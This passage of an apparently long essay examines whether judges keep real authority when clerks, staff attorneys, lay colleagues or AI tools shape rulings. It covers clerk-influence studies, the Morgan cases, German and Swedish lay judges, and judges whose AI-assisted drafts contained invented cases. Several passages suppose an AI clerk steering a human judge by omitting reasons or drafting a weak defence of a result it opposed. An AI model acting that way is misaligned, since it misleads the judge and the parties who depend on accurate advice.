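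Bonica and colleagues think the pattern suggests that clerks persuade justices, rather than that justices hand cases over to them. Justices who delegate should do so mostly in dull cases, but clerks' politics made no difference in those cases. They find this fairly reassuring, because a judge who listens to her staff still makes the decision herself.

The dull cases arguably deserve less weight if the question is real authority, because the study measures only political slant. If a clerk settles a minor tax case entirely on his own, his politics may give him no reason to prefer either side, so the statistics would show no influence even though he decided the case. Clerks' politics seemed to matter somewhat more in the chambers of justices who let clerks write first drafts, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference, so those results don't settle the question.

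The effect may also be larger than estimated. Correcting for clerks who never made a donation could raise the overall estimate by up to 40%, according to Bonica and colleagues. They also had to treat every clerk as equally involved in every case, although justices often assign a case to one clerk. Even on the reassuring reading, a human judge on a mixed court would be most open to a clerk's influence in close and important cases, which are probably the cases people reserved the seat for.

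### Looking for clerks in the prose

Rosenthal and Yoon tried to detect clerks' involvement from the text of opinions. They reasoned that a justice who writes alone should have a steadier style than one who relies on new clerks every year. To avoid measuring subject matter, they counted 63 common words such as "the", "also" and "which", which a writer uses at much the same rate in a tax case and a murder case.

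For each opinion and each word, let c be the actual count and e the count one would expect if the justice used that word at her average rate. The variability score for a justice with K opinions is:

V = [sum of (c − e)²/e over all opinions and words] ÷ [63 × (K − 1)]

The sum also includes one term per opinion for all the other words. If every opinion came from the same random mixture of words, V would be about 1, but every justice scored well above that. Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote his opinions in longhand, had the lowest score at 1.78, and Sandra Day O'Connor had the highest at 3.85. The Court's score rose from 2.66 under Chief Justice White in the 1910s to 3.59 under Chief Justice Roberts.

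As a check, Rosenthal and Yoon scored Richard Posner and Frank Easterbrook, two appeals judges known for writing their own opinions. Both scored lower than any justice then on the Court. *Judicial Ghostwriting* concludes that the results "strongly suggest" growing reliance on clerks. The companion statistical paper, *Detecting Multiple Authorship of United States Supreme Court Legal Decisions* (2011), says only that a variable style may indicate such reliance.

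The careful version is better because V tends to rise with opinion length. Suppose a judge uses "the" for 6% of her words in one opinion and 7% in another. In opinions of 1,000 words, each count is 5 away from the expected 65, which adds about 0.4 per opinion to the sum. In opinions of 5,000 words, each count is 25 away from the expected 325, which adds about 1.9. The same habits therefore contribute five times as much to the sum. A rough correction is to divide the part of V above 1 by the average opinion length in thousands of words.

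| Judge | How the judge is said to have drafted | Average words | V | (V − 1) per 1,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O'Connor | little known | 4,878 | 3.85 | 0.58 |
| Blackmun | left much to clerks | 4,353 | 3.70 | 0.62 |
| Rehnquist | clerks drafted almost everything | 3,458 | 3.01 | 0.58 |
| Scalia | took part in first drafts | 4,317 | 3.08 | 0.48 |
| Douglas | wrote his own | 2,069 | 2.53 | 0.74 |
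| Posner | wrote his own | 2,714 | 2.60 | 0.59 |
| Easterbrook | wrote nearly all his own | 2,400 | 2.42 | 0.59 |

With this correction, O'Connor and Posner are level and Douglas has the most variable style of the seven. The correction is crude and probably goes too far, since variation within a long opinion partly averages out. But much of the rise in V could be due to opinions roughly doubling in length over the century. Even without the correction, Rehnquist, who admitted that his clerks did the drafting, scores slightly lower than Scalia. The best evidence that clerks write opinions is still the statements of justices and clerks themselves.

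A recognisable style doesn't show who did the writing. Rosenthal and Yoon's software could tell Stephen Breyer's opinions from Ruth Bader Ginsburg's about 95% of the time, although the clerks changed every year. In *Lifting the American Supreme Court Veil* (2025), Avraham, Sharan and colleagues trained an algorithm on 4,069 opinions by 17 justices to identify the likely authors of unsigned ones. The styles may be recognisable because the justices edit heavily or because their clerks imitate them well. An AI clerk that imitates samples of a judge's writing might produce a more consistent style than she would herself, so a judge who depended on it completely could appear independent on this kind of test.

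### Staff attorneys and unsigned rulings

The Supreme Court is also an unusual court in which to study delegation, because each justice has four clerks and writes only seven to ten lengthy opinions a year. The federal courts of appeals have to decide whatever appeals people bring. William Richman and William Reynolds, two law professors, have argued for decades that these courts cope by no longer giving most appeals a judge's full attention. In their book *Injustice on Appeal*, as Jotwell summarises it, staff attorneys in a central office screen nearly all appeals for merit. The court then decides many of them, perhaps most, without oral argument and in a short unpublished memorandum.

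Richman and Reynolds say this has turned courts that must hear every appeal into courts that in practice choose which ones to hear. The title of their earlier article, *Elitism Expediency and the New Certiorari* (1996), makes the same comparison. (Its subtitle is "Requiem for the Learned Hand Tradition", after the appeals judge whose name a seller of AI clerks now uses.)

*Bottom-Rung Appeals* (McAlister, 2023) cites a study that found that 87% of federal appellate decisions were unpublished. That figure doesn't measure how many cases staff decided, because a ruling can be short and unpublished when the appeal is hopeless. But McAlister's *Downright Indifference* charges that staff attorneys resolve the appeals of people too poor to pay without "meaningful judicial oversight", and that the promised appeal often becomes a rubber stamp.

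This arrangement is much closer to the strong-clerk column in the earlier worked example than anything at the Supreme Court is. The judge has many cases and little time for each, and the staff attorney works for the court rather than for her. If McAlister is right, the fact that judges have always had clerks doesn't show that they keep real authority, because some may already have lost it over their least prominent cases without AI. The losing party in such a case would also find that loss of authority very hard to prove.

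### The one who decides must hear

The leading American case on this problem concerns the maximum rates that Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Agriculture, set in 1933 for agents trading livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The agents brought fifty lawsuits. The statute entitled them to a "full hearing", but they alleged that the Secretary had neither heard nor read the evidence or their arguments, and had relied on private talks with his staff.

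In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order would be invalid if the official who made it had not considered the evidence and argument. Chief Justice Hughes wrote that "the one who decides must hear", but he did not mean that the official had to be in the room. An examiner could take the testimony, and competent assistants could sift and analyse it. A bench memo is therefore acceptable under *Morgan*, but a decision by someone who has considered only the recommendation is not.

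According to OpenJurist's copy of the next ruling, the agents then got to question the Secretary. He testified that the bulky record had sat on his desk and that he had looked through parts of it to get the gist. He had taken the agents' briefs and a transcript of the oral argument home to read, and had discussed the proposed findings with his officials. When asked, he said the order was his own conclusion, then described it more exactly as his independent reaction to his staff's findings. Many judges with an AI clerk could truthfully describe their rulings the same way.

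The agents won again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Morgan v. United States* (1938) because the hearing was unfair. The officials who had argued the government's side also prepared the findings, and the agents never got a chance to answer them. The justices didn't base their ruling on how much the Secretary had read, and they said courts shouldn't probe his thinking if he had given the required hearing.

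The Supreme Court went further in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), after the agents had again questioned the Secretary about how he studied the record and consulted his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this questioning should never have happened, because nobody may examine a judge that way and an official who acts like a judge deserves the same respect.

The 1936 decision makes it unlawful to decide a case without considering it, but the 1941 decision rules out the most direct way of proving that this happened, which is to question the decision-maker. A challenger needs other evidence, such as an admission by the decision-maker or a strong sign of bad faith. There are good reasons for this rule, since every losing party would otherwise want to cross-examine the judge, but it protects judges who leave the thinking to others as much as it protects conscientious ones. A court's software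 might now record that a judge opened a 14,000-page file for four minutes, and it is unclear whether the rule against probing her mind would keep that log out of evidence.

### Judges who sign a party's words

When a judge copies from a litigant, at least the source of the words is known. *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985) began when a North Carolina town passed over Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, for recreation director and hired a younger man. After a trial, the judge sent the parties a short memorandum finding that the city had discriminated against Anderson because of her sex and explaining why. He then asked her lawyer to write detailed findings, let the city object to them and issued a version that differed from the lawyer's in organisation and content.

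An appeals court reversed after examining these findings with special suspicion because of where they came from. The Supreme Court reinstated the judgment. It criticised judges who adopt a winning party's findings word for word, but held that even those findings are the judge's own and that an appeals court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. Here it saw no reason to doubt that the findings reflected the judge's considered conclusions. He had chosen the winner before anyone drafted findings for him, much as a judge does with Volokh's "Judicial Staff Attorney 1.0".

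Copying therefore proves very little in an American court. A challenger would have a stronger case if the judge had asked for the draft before reaching a decision, given the other side no chance to respond and signed it unchanged. But even then the challenger would probably have to show that the findings were wrong. In an Alabama death-penalty case, a state judge adopted the prosecutors' 89-page proposed order within a day. A federal appeals judge said he didn't believe for a second that anyone could have gone through it all in that time. His court strongly criticised the shortcut in a footnote but upheld the order, under a standard that requires great deference to state courts.

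Canada's leading case involved even more copying. Eric Cojocaru suffered a brain injury at birth, and he and his mother sued a Vancouver hospital and its staff. After a 30-day trial, Justice Groves found the hospital, a nurse and three doctors liable and awarded $4 million. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) reports that he took 321 of the 368 paragraphs in his reasons almost word for word from the plaintiffs' closing submissions, without saying so. He wrote 40 in his own words, and the other seven were a mixture.

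The majority of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. Judges are presumed to have done their job honestly and independently, and the majority thought that copying on this scale was enough by itself to rebut that presumption. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously disagreed. Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn't Wrong of Itself* (2013) reports the Court's holding that copying a party's submissions, with or without credit, isn't by itself a ground for reversal. The challenger must show that a reasonable person who knew all the circumstances would conclude that the judge hadn't put his mind to the issues and decided them independently.

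Groves had visibly disagreed with the side he copied, which counted in his favour. According to Mondaq's *Judicial cut and paste as acceptable as ever*, he rejected some of the plaintiffs' key submissions, which suggests that he had thought about the others too. The Supreme Court accepted that he had made up his own mind, but it then considered whether he had got the case right and overturned most of his decision, upholding liability against only one defendant.

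This approach is sensible for a party's submissions, but it would give little protection against an AI clerk. The plaintiffs' closing submissions were in the court file, so the hospital's lawyers could compare them with the judgment and count the copied paragraphs. An AI clerk's draft normally stays in chambers, so nobody outside can tell how much of the judgment the judge wrote or whether she accepted the whole draft. She also has a better excuse for copying than Groves did, because her draft doesn't come from a party trying to win.

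### How an AI clerk differs

Evidence from human judges and their clerks suggests that a judge can let others draft her judgments and still decide the cases herself, at least when she has few cases, several clerks and a view of her own. Some of what protects her independence comes from ordinary facts about employing people, which nobody designed for that purpose.

Justices pick their own clerks and can use the choice to guard against their own habits of thought. Antonin Scalia often hired one liberal "counter-clerk" to argue with him, as the A-Mark Foundation notes. Justices can also choose clerks who agree with them, and since the 1990s they have tended to hire people who previously worked for like-minded judges. In both cases they know roughly what kind of clerk they are hiring, which may not be true of an AI clerk that the court has bought.

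Supreme Court clerks usually leave after a year, and Bonica and colleagues found that their measurable influence on votes ends when they leave. Because of this turnover, a judge has always seen far more cases than her clerks, which gives her a reason to doubt them. An AI clerk might serve for a judge's whole career and know more law than she does from the first day.

Human clerks also differ from one another. If four of them discuss a case, one may have noticed a precedent that the others missed, and the judge can use their disagreements to decide what to check. Asking the same model four times is a poor substitute because it may repeat one mistake in different words. A court could buy several systems, but models trained on similar data may miss the same things.

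Finally, a human clerk is slow. If he needs two weeks to read a long record and draft an opinion, the judge has that time to read the briefs and form a view, and even four clerks can't produce drafts faster than she can review them. An AI clerk could draft an opinion in every pending appeal by the next morning. Unless the judge deliberately lets the drafts wait, her own reading becomes the only thing delaying the court's work.

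## What lay judges beside professional judges show

A law clerk often knows the case best but has no vote. Lay judges have no legal training, but they sit beside professional judges and have a full vote. Their professional colleagues know the law better and have often read a file the lay judges haven't seen. A human in a reserved seat on a digital court could be in the same position as a lay judge, even if she is a good lawyer by human standards.

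Machura, Kutnjak Ivković and Hans (2023), in *Recent Developments about Lay Judges in the European Union*, count 18 EU countries with mixed criminal courts, where lay and professional judges decide cases together. Germany has well over 100,000 lay judges, according to Machura's *Understanding the German Mixed Tribunal* (2016). They serve for five years and sit a few days each year, so they gain some experience. Unlike American jurors, they deliberate with the professional judge, who can try to persuade them.

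### How many votes the lay judges need

A German criminal case of medium gravity usually goes to one professional judge and two lay assessors. All three vote on guilt and sentence, and their votes count equally. According to Rönnau, in *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Justice System*, any decision on guilt or punishment that goes against the defendant needs a two-thirds majority. Administrative courts, which hear citizens' complaints against the authorities, need only a simple majority. What the lay judges can do therefore varies a good deal from court to court:

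| German court | Professional judges | Lay judges | Votes needed | What the lay judges can do if they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower criminal court | 1 | 2 | 2 of 3 to convict | Convict or acquit against the professional's vote |
| Grand Criminal Chamber, for serious crimes | 3 | 2 | 4 of 5 to convict | Block a conviction, but not impose one |
| Administrative court | 3 | 2 | 3 of 5 to decide | Nothing, unless a professional joins them |

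Machura considers it proven that lay judges need a clear majority to have the most influence. When they are in the minority, professionals who have worked together for years can settle the case among themselves. Even a majority helps only if the lay judges agree with one another. Rennig (2001), in *Influence of Lay Assessors and Giving Reasons for the Judgement*, reports anecdotal evidence that they have almost no chance of prevailing otherwise.

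German judges rarely take a formal vote. They usually talk until everyone seems to agree. If they do vote, the lay judges go first, which is meant to protect them from the professional's influence. But on a bench with only one professional, that judge proposes a result before the lay judges vote, which weakens the protection.

### Who has read the file

The presiding judge in a German criminal court reads the file before the trial, forms a theory of the case and tests it in open court. The lay judges normally don't see the file. Some get no explanation of the case, and others get a short introduction on the day, which Machura says can range from a neutral outline to an attempt to steer them. Lay judges seldom ask questions during the trial, partly because they don't know what the file contains.

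German courts traditionally justified keeping the case file from lay judges by saying that they would confuse what they had read with what they heard at the trial, and the law allows a verdict to rest only on the trial. The courts trusted professional judges to keep the two apart. Many scholars find this reasoning patronising. Lay judges may now read the accusation and the main facts supporting it, but not the entire file.

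Rönnau would keep the restriction for a better reason. The file mostly reflects the police investigation, and people tend to hold on to the first view they form of a case. The presiding judge has already decided that the evidence is strong enough for a trial. Only the lay judges form their view entirely from what happens in the courtroom, so they may notice that a witness was much less convincing than her written statement. Machura replies that if files prejudice their readers, the remedy should apply to professional judges too.

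Lay judges in administrative courts have a right to read the file. Machura surveyed 301 of them in two German states and found that 23% had read the file before their most recent hearing, 28% during it, and 10% both before and during. Those who hadn't read it were less likely to get a dissenting opinion accepted. This is only a correlation between the lay judges' own reports, and someone keen enough to read the file may also argue harder. Still, the result held in an analysis that included several other factors, including how much opportunity the presiding judge gave them to speak. Years of service made no significant difference.

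Getting the case file doesn't seem to make up for being outnumbered, though. About half of the administrative lay judges said that at least some cases during their service would have ended differently without lay judges. In the lower criminal courts of Bochum and Frankfurt, where lay judges don't get the file but outnumber the professional two to one, more than 70% said the same. The comparison is rough because the courts hear different kinds of disputes, and earlier studies found administrative judges rather hostile to lay participation.

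A human judge who relies on a six-page summary from an AI clerk could start with someone else's view of the case, as the German presiding judge does, but lack the details she would need to challenge it, as the lay judges do.

### How often German lay judges disagree

In a study of American juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked professional judges whether they would have decided the cases differently. Casper and Zeisel (1972) then surveyed German presiding judges about the lay judges who sat with them, for *Lay Judges in the German Criminal Courts*. Casper concluded that German lay judges "exercise independent judgment in criminal cases" and bring the community's values and experience to them, much as American juries do.

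That verdict is favourable, but lay and professional judges did not usually disagree. According to Casper and Zeisel's later book, as cited by Machura, they generally begin deliberating with a similar impression of the case, especially if the defendant has pleaded guilty. In a more recent study by Andreas Glöckner and a colleague, which Machura also cites, lay judges said they would have favoured a different result from the professionals in 4% to 5% of cases. Christoph Rennig likewise concluded from his survey that people saw the lay judges' general influence on judgments as fairly low.

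Lay judges rarely disagree with professional judges, but this alone is weak evidence for critics' claim that lay judges have no real influence. Police, prosecutors and a judge have already filtered out most of the doubtful cases before trial. Many lay judges are also well-educated, middle-class people in their fifties and sixties whose views resemble those of the professionals. In clear cases, lay judges who decide independently will agree with the professionals as often as those who defer to them.

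Surveys may also miss disagreements that fade during the discussion. Machura describes deliberations that flow until many participants feel the result is more or less what they had in mind. A lay judge who was gently talked out of her first view might honestly report that she never disagreed. The presiding judges' reports in Casper and Zeisel's survey had a similar problem, since a judge who persuades his colleagues early has no dissent to report.

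Some of this persuasion relies on knowledge that lay judges can't check. One lay judge told Machura that they often ask the presiding judge how courts have decided similar cases, which lets him "decisively control and influence" the decision. A study of Austrian courts found that professional judges may persuade a dissenter by invoking the usual practice, which only they know. An AI clerk that had read every sentencing decision in the country could do this much more convincingly. It might describe the usual practice correctly but leave out the good reasons for departing from it.

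Even when German lay judges win the vote, they neither draft nor sign the judgment. Machura lists several tricks open to a presiding judge they have outvoted, such as putting obvious mistakes into the written reasons so that an appeals court will overturn the result. This must be rare, and it is a serious breach of duty. But a human judge who wins a vote on a digital court will also need someone to write a competent defence of her result, and a clerk that had recommended the opposite could write a weak one without anyone intending it.

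### Swedish lay judges who bring a party with them

In Sweden, a serious criminal case goes to one professional judge and three lay judges. Political parties nominate the lay judges and local councils appoint them for four years. Each lay judge's vote counts as much as the professional's, and conviction requires a majority, so the three lay judges can convict a defendant whom the professional would acquit.

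The district court in Gothenburg assigns lay judges to cases more or less at random, which allows a better test of their influence than asking people about their own. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2015) covers 956 cases of crimes against the person from 2009 to 2012. With random assignment, differences in conviction rates between groups of lay judges can't come from one group getting guiltier defendants, except by chance.

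A single lay judge's party made a large difference in some cases. If one of the three lay judges came from the Swedish Democrats, a far-right party that opposes immigration, the chance of conviction for defendants with Arabic-sounding names rose by 17 percentage points. If one came from Vänster, a far-left party with a feminist platform, the chance of conviction in cases with a female victim rose by 14 points.

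The figure for the Swedish Democrats probably rests on few defendants. Swedish Democrats sat in about 9% of the observations, and 255 defendants had Arabic-sounding names, so random assignment would bring the two together only about 23 times. The same reasoning gives something like 115 defendants for the Vänster figure. Anwar and colleagues report that both results hold under a variety of statistical checks, but the exact size of the Swedish Democrat figure deserves some caution.

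Convicting takes three votes out of four, so one lay judge decides the case when the other three judges split two to one in favour of conviction. Anwar and colleagues simulated verdicts in which lay judges didn't influence each other and found that most of the party effect came from these decisive votes. Members of both parties also drew more centrist colleagues toward their positions, especially less experienced ones. Some of those colleagues seem to have switched only to make the decision unanimous, when their votes could no longer change the outcome. At least a third of Vänster members' influence on their colleagues affected outcomes, but almost none of the Swedish Democrats' did.

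Access to the case file can't explain why Swedish lay judges appear so much more influential than German ones, since the Swedish lay judges don't know which case they will hear until they arrive at the courthouse. The number of votes doesn't explain much either, because lay judges also have a majority in Germany's lower criminal courts.

Settled prior views are a more likely explanation. In a Swedish voter survey, supporters of the Sweden Democrats were 28 percentage points more likely than Social Democrats to favour more law and order. A lay judge with a firm view of this kind can resist the professional judge without having read the case file or knowing much law. A German lay judge whose general outlook is close to the professional's has less basis for resisting.

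Part of the contrast may come from how researchers measured influence. The German surveys asked how often lay judges disagreed with professionals, while Anwar and colleagues compared lay judges from different parties with each other. Professional judges in Gothenburg recorded a dissent in only about 3% of observations, so a survey asking how often lay judges had overruled them would have made Swedish lay judges look unimportant too. The Swedish lay judges' effect was concentrated in particular kinds of cases, somewhat like that of US Supreme Court clerks. Nobody appears to have run Anwar and colleagues' test on randomly assigned German lay judges.

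The Swedish results suggest that a human judge won't always follow the expert in the room, but they also show worse outcomes for defendants with Arabic-sounding names. Choosing someone with strong beliefs for a reserved judgeship might make her less likely to defer to her AI clerk, but there is a risk that she would resist good evidence as well as bad advice.

### The clerk in the magistrates' room

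Lay magistrates in England usually sit without a professional judge. They have a legally qualified adviser, once known as the clerk, who has no vote. This arrangement is closer than the German one to a human judge with an AI clerk.

In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924), a motorcyclist, McCarthy, was charged with dangerous driving after a collision. The acting clerk belonged to the law firm that represented the other party in a claim for damages against McCarthy. When the magistrates retired to consider their verdict, the clerk went with them in case they needed legal advice. The magistrates convicted McCarthy and later swore that they had not consulted the clerk, who had been careful not to mention the case.

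The High Court accepted this but still quashed the conviction. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, held that justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". The clerk's presence in the room and his firm's interest in the outcome were together enough to quash the conviction.

Under this rule, McCarthy didn't have to prove what the magistrates were thinking. The livestock agents in the *Morgan* cases met that difficulty when the US Supreme Court eventually ruled out questioning the official about how he had decided. The rule could also help a litigant whose opponent made the judge's AI clerk, since he would only have to point to the connection. It wouldn't help against a biased clerk with no visible interest in the case. If one company supplied every clerk available to a court, a strict version of the rule might leave nobody able to advise the judge.

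Current practice directions for the criminal courts limit what the adviser may do. She can advise magistrates on law, procedure and the available sentences, and remind them of the evidence from her notes, but she must not take part in finding the facts. She should join them in private only when they ask. Any legal advice she gives there is provisional until she repeats it in open court and the parties have a chance to comment.

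An AI clerk's bench memo is hard to keep within these limits, because summarising a 14,000-page record means choosing which facts the judge will see. The parties also can't correct a memo that stays in chambers. But the English rules show that a court can let lay judges rely on an expert for the law without keeping all of the expert's advice secret.

### A single human among digital judges

The earlier worked example assumed that one judge decides each case. On a panel of one human and two digital judges, the human's vote changes the result only when the digital judges disagree. If they disagree in four cases out of 100, her vote can decide at most those four. Two copies of the same model might disagree even less. In the remaining cases, she can change the result only by persuading a digital judge, and the Swedish evidence on persuasion concerns humans who care what their colleagues think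 of them. Nobody knows whether digital judges would try to avoid dissent in the same way.

A second human on the panel would give a lone human judge an ally, but the German administrative courts suggest that two lay judges still achieve little against three professional judges when a simple majority decides. In the Grand Criminal Chamber, where a conviction requires a two-thirds majority, the same two could block it.

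A reserved judge may also lack the German lay judge's best source of independence, the trial itself. Lay and professional judges watch the same witnesses at the same speed, and a layperson may be just as good at telling whether a witness is lying. An appeal about computing time might involve no witnesses, only a long record that the human judge's digital colleagues read in seconds. She would then have to learn the facts from her own reading of the record or from the clerk's.

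A human judge who sits with digital judges could still do some good without winning votes. Rönnau argues that professional judges who have to explain their reasoning to laypeople in simple terms sometimes have to rephrase or reconsider it. Digital judges might have to do the same for her, provided she keeps asking until she understands and doesn't settle for an explanation that merely sounds clear.

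German labour courts also show one way to answer the objection that a judge who speaks for human interests can't be fair to a digital litigant. They seat one lay judge from the employees' side and one from the employers' side, with a professional judge presiding. A similar bench, with one judge from each group, could hear a dispute between a human and a digital mind, but it would be hard to find a presiding judge who belongs to neither group.

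## Judges known to have used AI

Judges don't generally have to explain how they prepared a ruling, so most known cases of AI use come from judges who chose to mention it or had to after making mistakes. These cases show fairly well what the AI did, but less about whether the judge had already chosen the result, which matters most for real authority. A judge who reads an AI draft before deciding may only be agreeing with it, while one who decides first and then asks for a draft is using something like Volokh's "Judicial Staff Attorney 1.0".

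### Judges who disclosed it themselves

In January 2023 Juan Manuel Padilla, a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, heard an appeal about whether an autistic boy's family had to pay fees for his therapy. He asked ChatGPT whether the law exempted autistic minors from such fees, and it said yes. He copied the answer into his ruling and found for the boy, as the lower court had. In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process because Padilla had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot. The court was right to ask which came first, but a judge may not have thought of his reasons in the order the judgment gives them.

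Sir Colin Birss told a conference in September 2023 that he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph it wrote in a judgment. He knew the field well enough to recognise the paragraph as correct. That knowledge is a good safeguard for a specialist, but on a court with both human and AI judges, a human judge might often be the member who knows the field least.

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots what words mean in two 2024 cases. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, an insurer refused to defend a landscaper over an injury on a trampoline he had installed at ground level. Newsom asked two chatbots whether installing it counted as "landscaping", and both answered yes. In *United States v. Deleon*, he asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means, to see how much the answers varied. The court decided both cases on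 other grounds, and Newsom described his experiments in separate opinions, although *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) cites a Reuters story whose headline describes the *Deleon* experiment as one "to help decide case". Newsom published his questions and the answers, so anyone who disagreed could repeat the experiments.

Christopher McNall, a British tax judge, used AI in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), a First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber) case concerning eleven appeals with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted the tax authority to hand over five categories of documents. McNall used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which the judiciary provides to its judges, mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use AI for legal research, and he wrote that the judgment he applied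 was "entirely mine".

McNall also said he chose this case because it was a procedural dispute that he could decide on written submissions, without hearing witnesses or judging anyone's honesty. He ordered a further search for the first two categories of documents, narrowed the next two and refused the fifth. Neither side had proposed this compromise, which suggests independent thought but doesn't prove it, since a chatbot could also have proposed one. Because the summaries came before the decision, he had to check them for omissions as well as errors.

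McNall, a UK tribunal judge, used AI to draft a ruling that appears to be the first published UK decision of its kind, according to Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling*. He noted that judges aren't generally obliged to describe their preparatory work. If he hadn't disclosed his use of AI, the decision would probably have looked like any other.

Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who says he drafts with AI only after deciding, also limits this to areas of law he knows particularly well, Wu reports. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) describes how he compared an AI draft with his own work. He wrote a 130-page ruling in the traditional way and recorded how long it took. After releasing it, he had an AI tool draft findings of fact from the public filings. He estimates that with such a tool the parties could have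 had a checked ruling in two months instead of ten.

Since he finished his own ruling first, the AI draft could not have influenced it. If he had the AI write the draft first, deciding the outcome beforehand would protect him less than it seems to. A judge may know who should win before drafting starts, but 130 pages of findings and conclusions contain many smaller decisions about which witness to believe and which facts matter. He probably used to make those decisions during some of the eight months he would save. Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, uses AI for initial drafts of orders, so the same concern applies to her unless she settles the details beforehand.

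### Drafts that escaped from chambers

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both for explanations, and their letters describe in detail work that normally stays private.

Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, was hearing a lawsuit by investors who said the drug company CorMedix had misled them. On 30 June he issued an opinion refusing to dismiss the case. Three weeks later the company's lawyers wrote to say that the opinion contained serious mistakes. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of their letter, the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that they had not made, credited quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and said other courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had in fact dismissed.

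Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His chambers already had an unwritten ban on this. Several levels of review, including a citation check, should have caught the errors, but someone had placed an early draft on the public record by mistake. He removed the draft the day after the lawyers' letter, put the ban in writing and strengthened the review process. Grassley complained that the corrected opinion never mentioned the withdrawn one, but Neals pointed to a footnote that does.

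Neals again refused to dismiss the case in his corrected opinion, issued in August, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*. He may have chosen that result before the intern began, in which case the AI supplied bad support for a decision he had already made. Or the draft may have come first, and he later found better reasons for its conclusion. He didn't say in his letter when he decided, and Grassley didn't ask in his eight questions.

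Most of the mistakes that Grassley lists also favored the investors. Invented refusals to dismiss other cases made the judge's own refusal look more normal, and invented company statements made the investors' claim look stronger. This would happen if the intern asked ChatGPT to support a result the judge had already chosen. But if the judge hadn't yet chosen one, the same mistakes would make a wrong result harder to notice.

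The second case involved Henry Wingate, the Mississippi judge whose restraining order cited declarations by fictitious people. The order, dated 20 July, paused a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The Senate Judiciary Committee lists other errors the state's lawyers found, such as naming parties who weren't in the case and misquoting the law. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to compile public information from the case file, and that this draft had also entered the public record without its normal review. He replaced the order after three days.

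Wingate had earlier called the mistakes "clerical". In his letter he explained that he meant unchecked information, not errors in the core legal reasoning or the result. This is hard to accept in full, because a court needs evidence that someone will otherwise suffer harm before it issues a restraining order, and fictitious people can't provide that evidence. A second law clerk now independently reviews every draft before it reaches him, and staff attach printed copies of every case it cites. The printouts should make invented precedents easy to catch, but someone still has to compare the draft with the case file to notice an invented witness.

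In a Senate Judiciary Committee statement, Grassley's office says the judges "approved" the inaccurate orders, which would mean they failed to check what they approved. Both judges say instead that staff posted drafts by mistake. If so, two rulings took effect under the judges' names before they had finished deciding what to say, and at least for a few days they had even less control than a judge who signs whatever her clerk recommends.

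Carlos Richeri, a criminal judge in the Argentine province of Chubut, convicted a man of robbery in 2025 in a judgment he wrote with help from a chatbot. The judgment still contained a line from the chatbot introducing a re-edited section as ready to copy and paste. Appeals judges in Esquel noticed the line while reviewing the case. They annulled the conviction, ordered a new trial before a different judge and referred Richeri's conduct to the province's highest court. They said that a judge can't delegate the decision, and that nobody could reconstruct what Richeri had asked the chatbot or how much of the reasoning came from it.

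Richeri may have decided to convict before he opened the chatbot, then used it only to tidy his prose. The leftover line fits that explanation because it mentions re-editing a section, which must already have existed, but the chatbot could have written the earlier version too. The appeals judges effectively resolved this uncertainty against him. In the last *Morgan* case, the US Supreme Court instead protected the official from questions about his thinking.

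### Orders that a party's lawyer wrote

Judges can also sign AI text without using AI or employing anyone who does. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia husband had divorced his wife after notifying her only through a published notice. She had moved to Texas, and she asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her. The trial judge refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases.

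The husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had apparently prepared the order. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Trial Court Cites Likely AI-Hallucinated Cases (Possibly Borrowed from Party's Filing)* (2025) notes that judges in many state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders. Lynch had cited the order's two fictitious cases in an earlier filing, so the judge had at least two chances to look them up. The wife pointed them out on appeal, but Lynch didn't respond, and 11 of the 15 citations in her own appeal brief were either fictitious or irrelevant.

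In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins (2025) wrote for the appeals court that it could not meaningfully review a ruling that relied on fictitious cases. The court cancelled the order, required a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most the law allowed. The judges suspected AI but made no finding about "who (or what)" had inserted the cases, or about whether the trial judge had chosen the winner before asking for a draft.

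The wife had no transcript of the hearing, which would normally have defeated her challenge to the judge's factual findings, because appeals courts presume that trial judges follow the law. Watkins held that the fictitious cases rebutted this presumption. They therefore helped her challenge in a way that copying alone rarely does in American courts, as *Anderson* shows. If Lynch had cited two real cases that weakly supported her client, the judge could have signed the same order with just as little thought, and it would probably have survived the appeal.

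Less than three months after the *Shahid* decision, another Georgia judge signed an order with the same problem in a murder case. *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, a May 2026 decision of the state's Supreme Court, concerns a woman serving a life sentence who had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, used AI to write her briefs opposing the request and a proposed order denying it, and did not verify the citations. The trial court's order, which Leslie had largely prepared, contained at least nine citations to cases that don't exist or don't support the point they are cited for.

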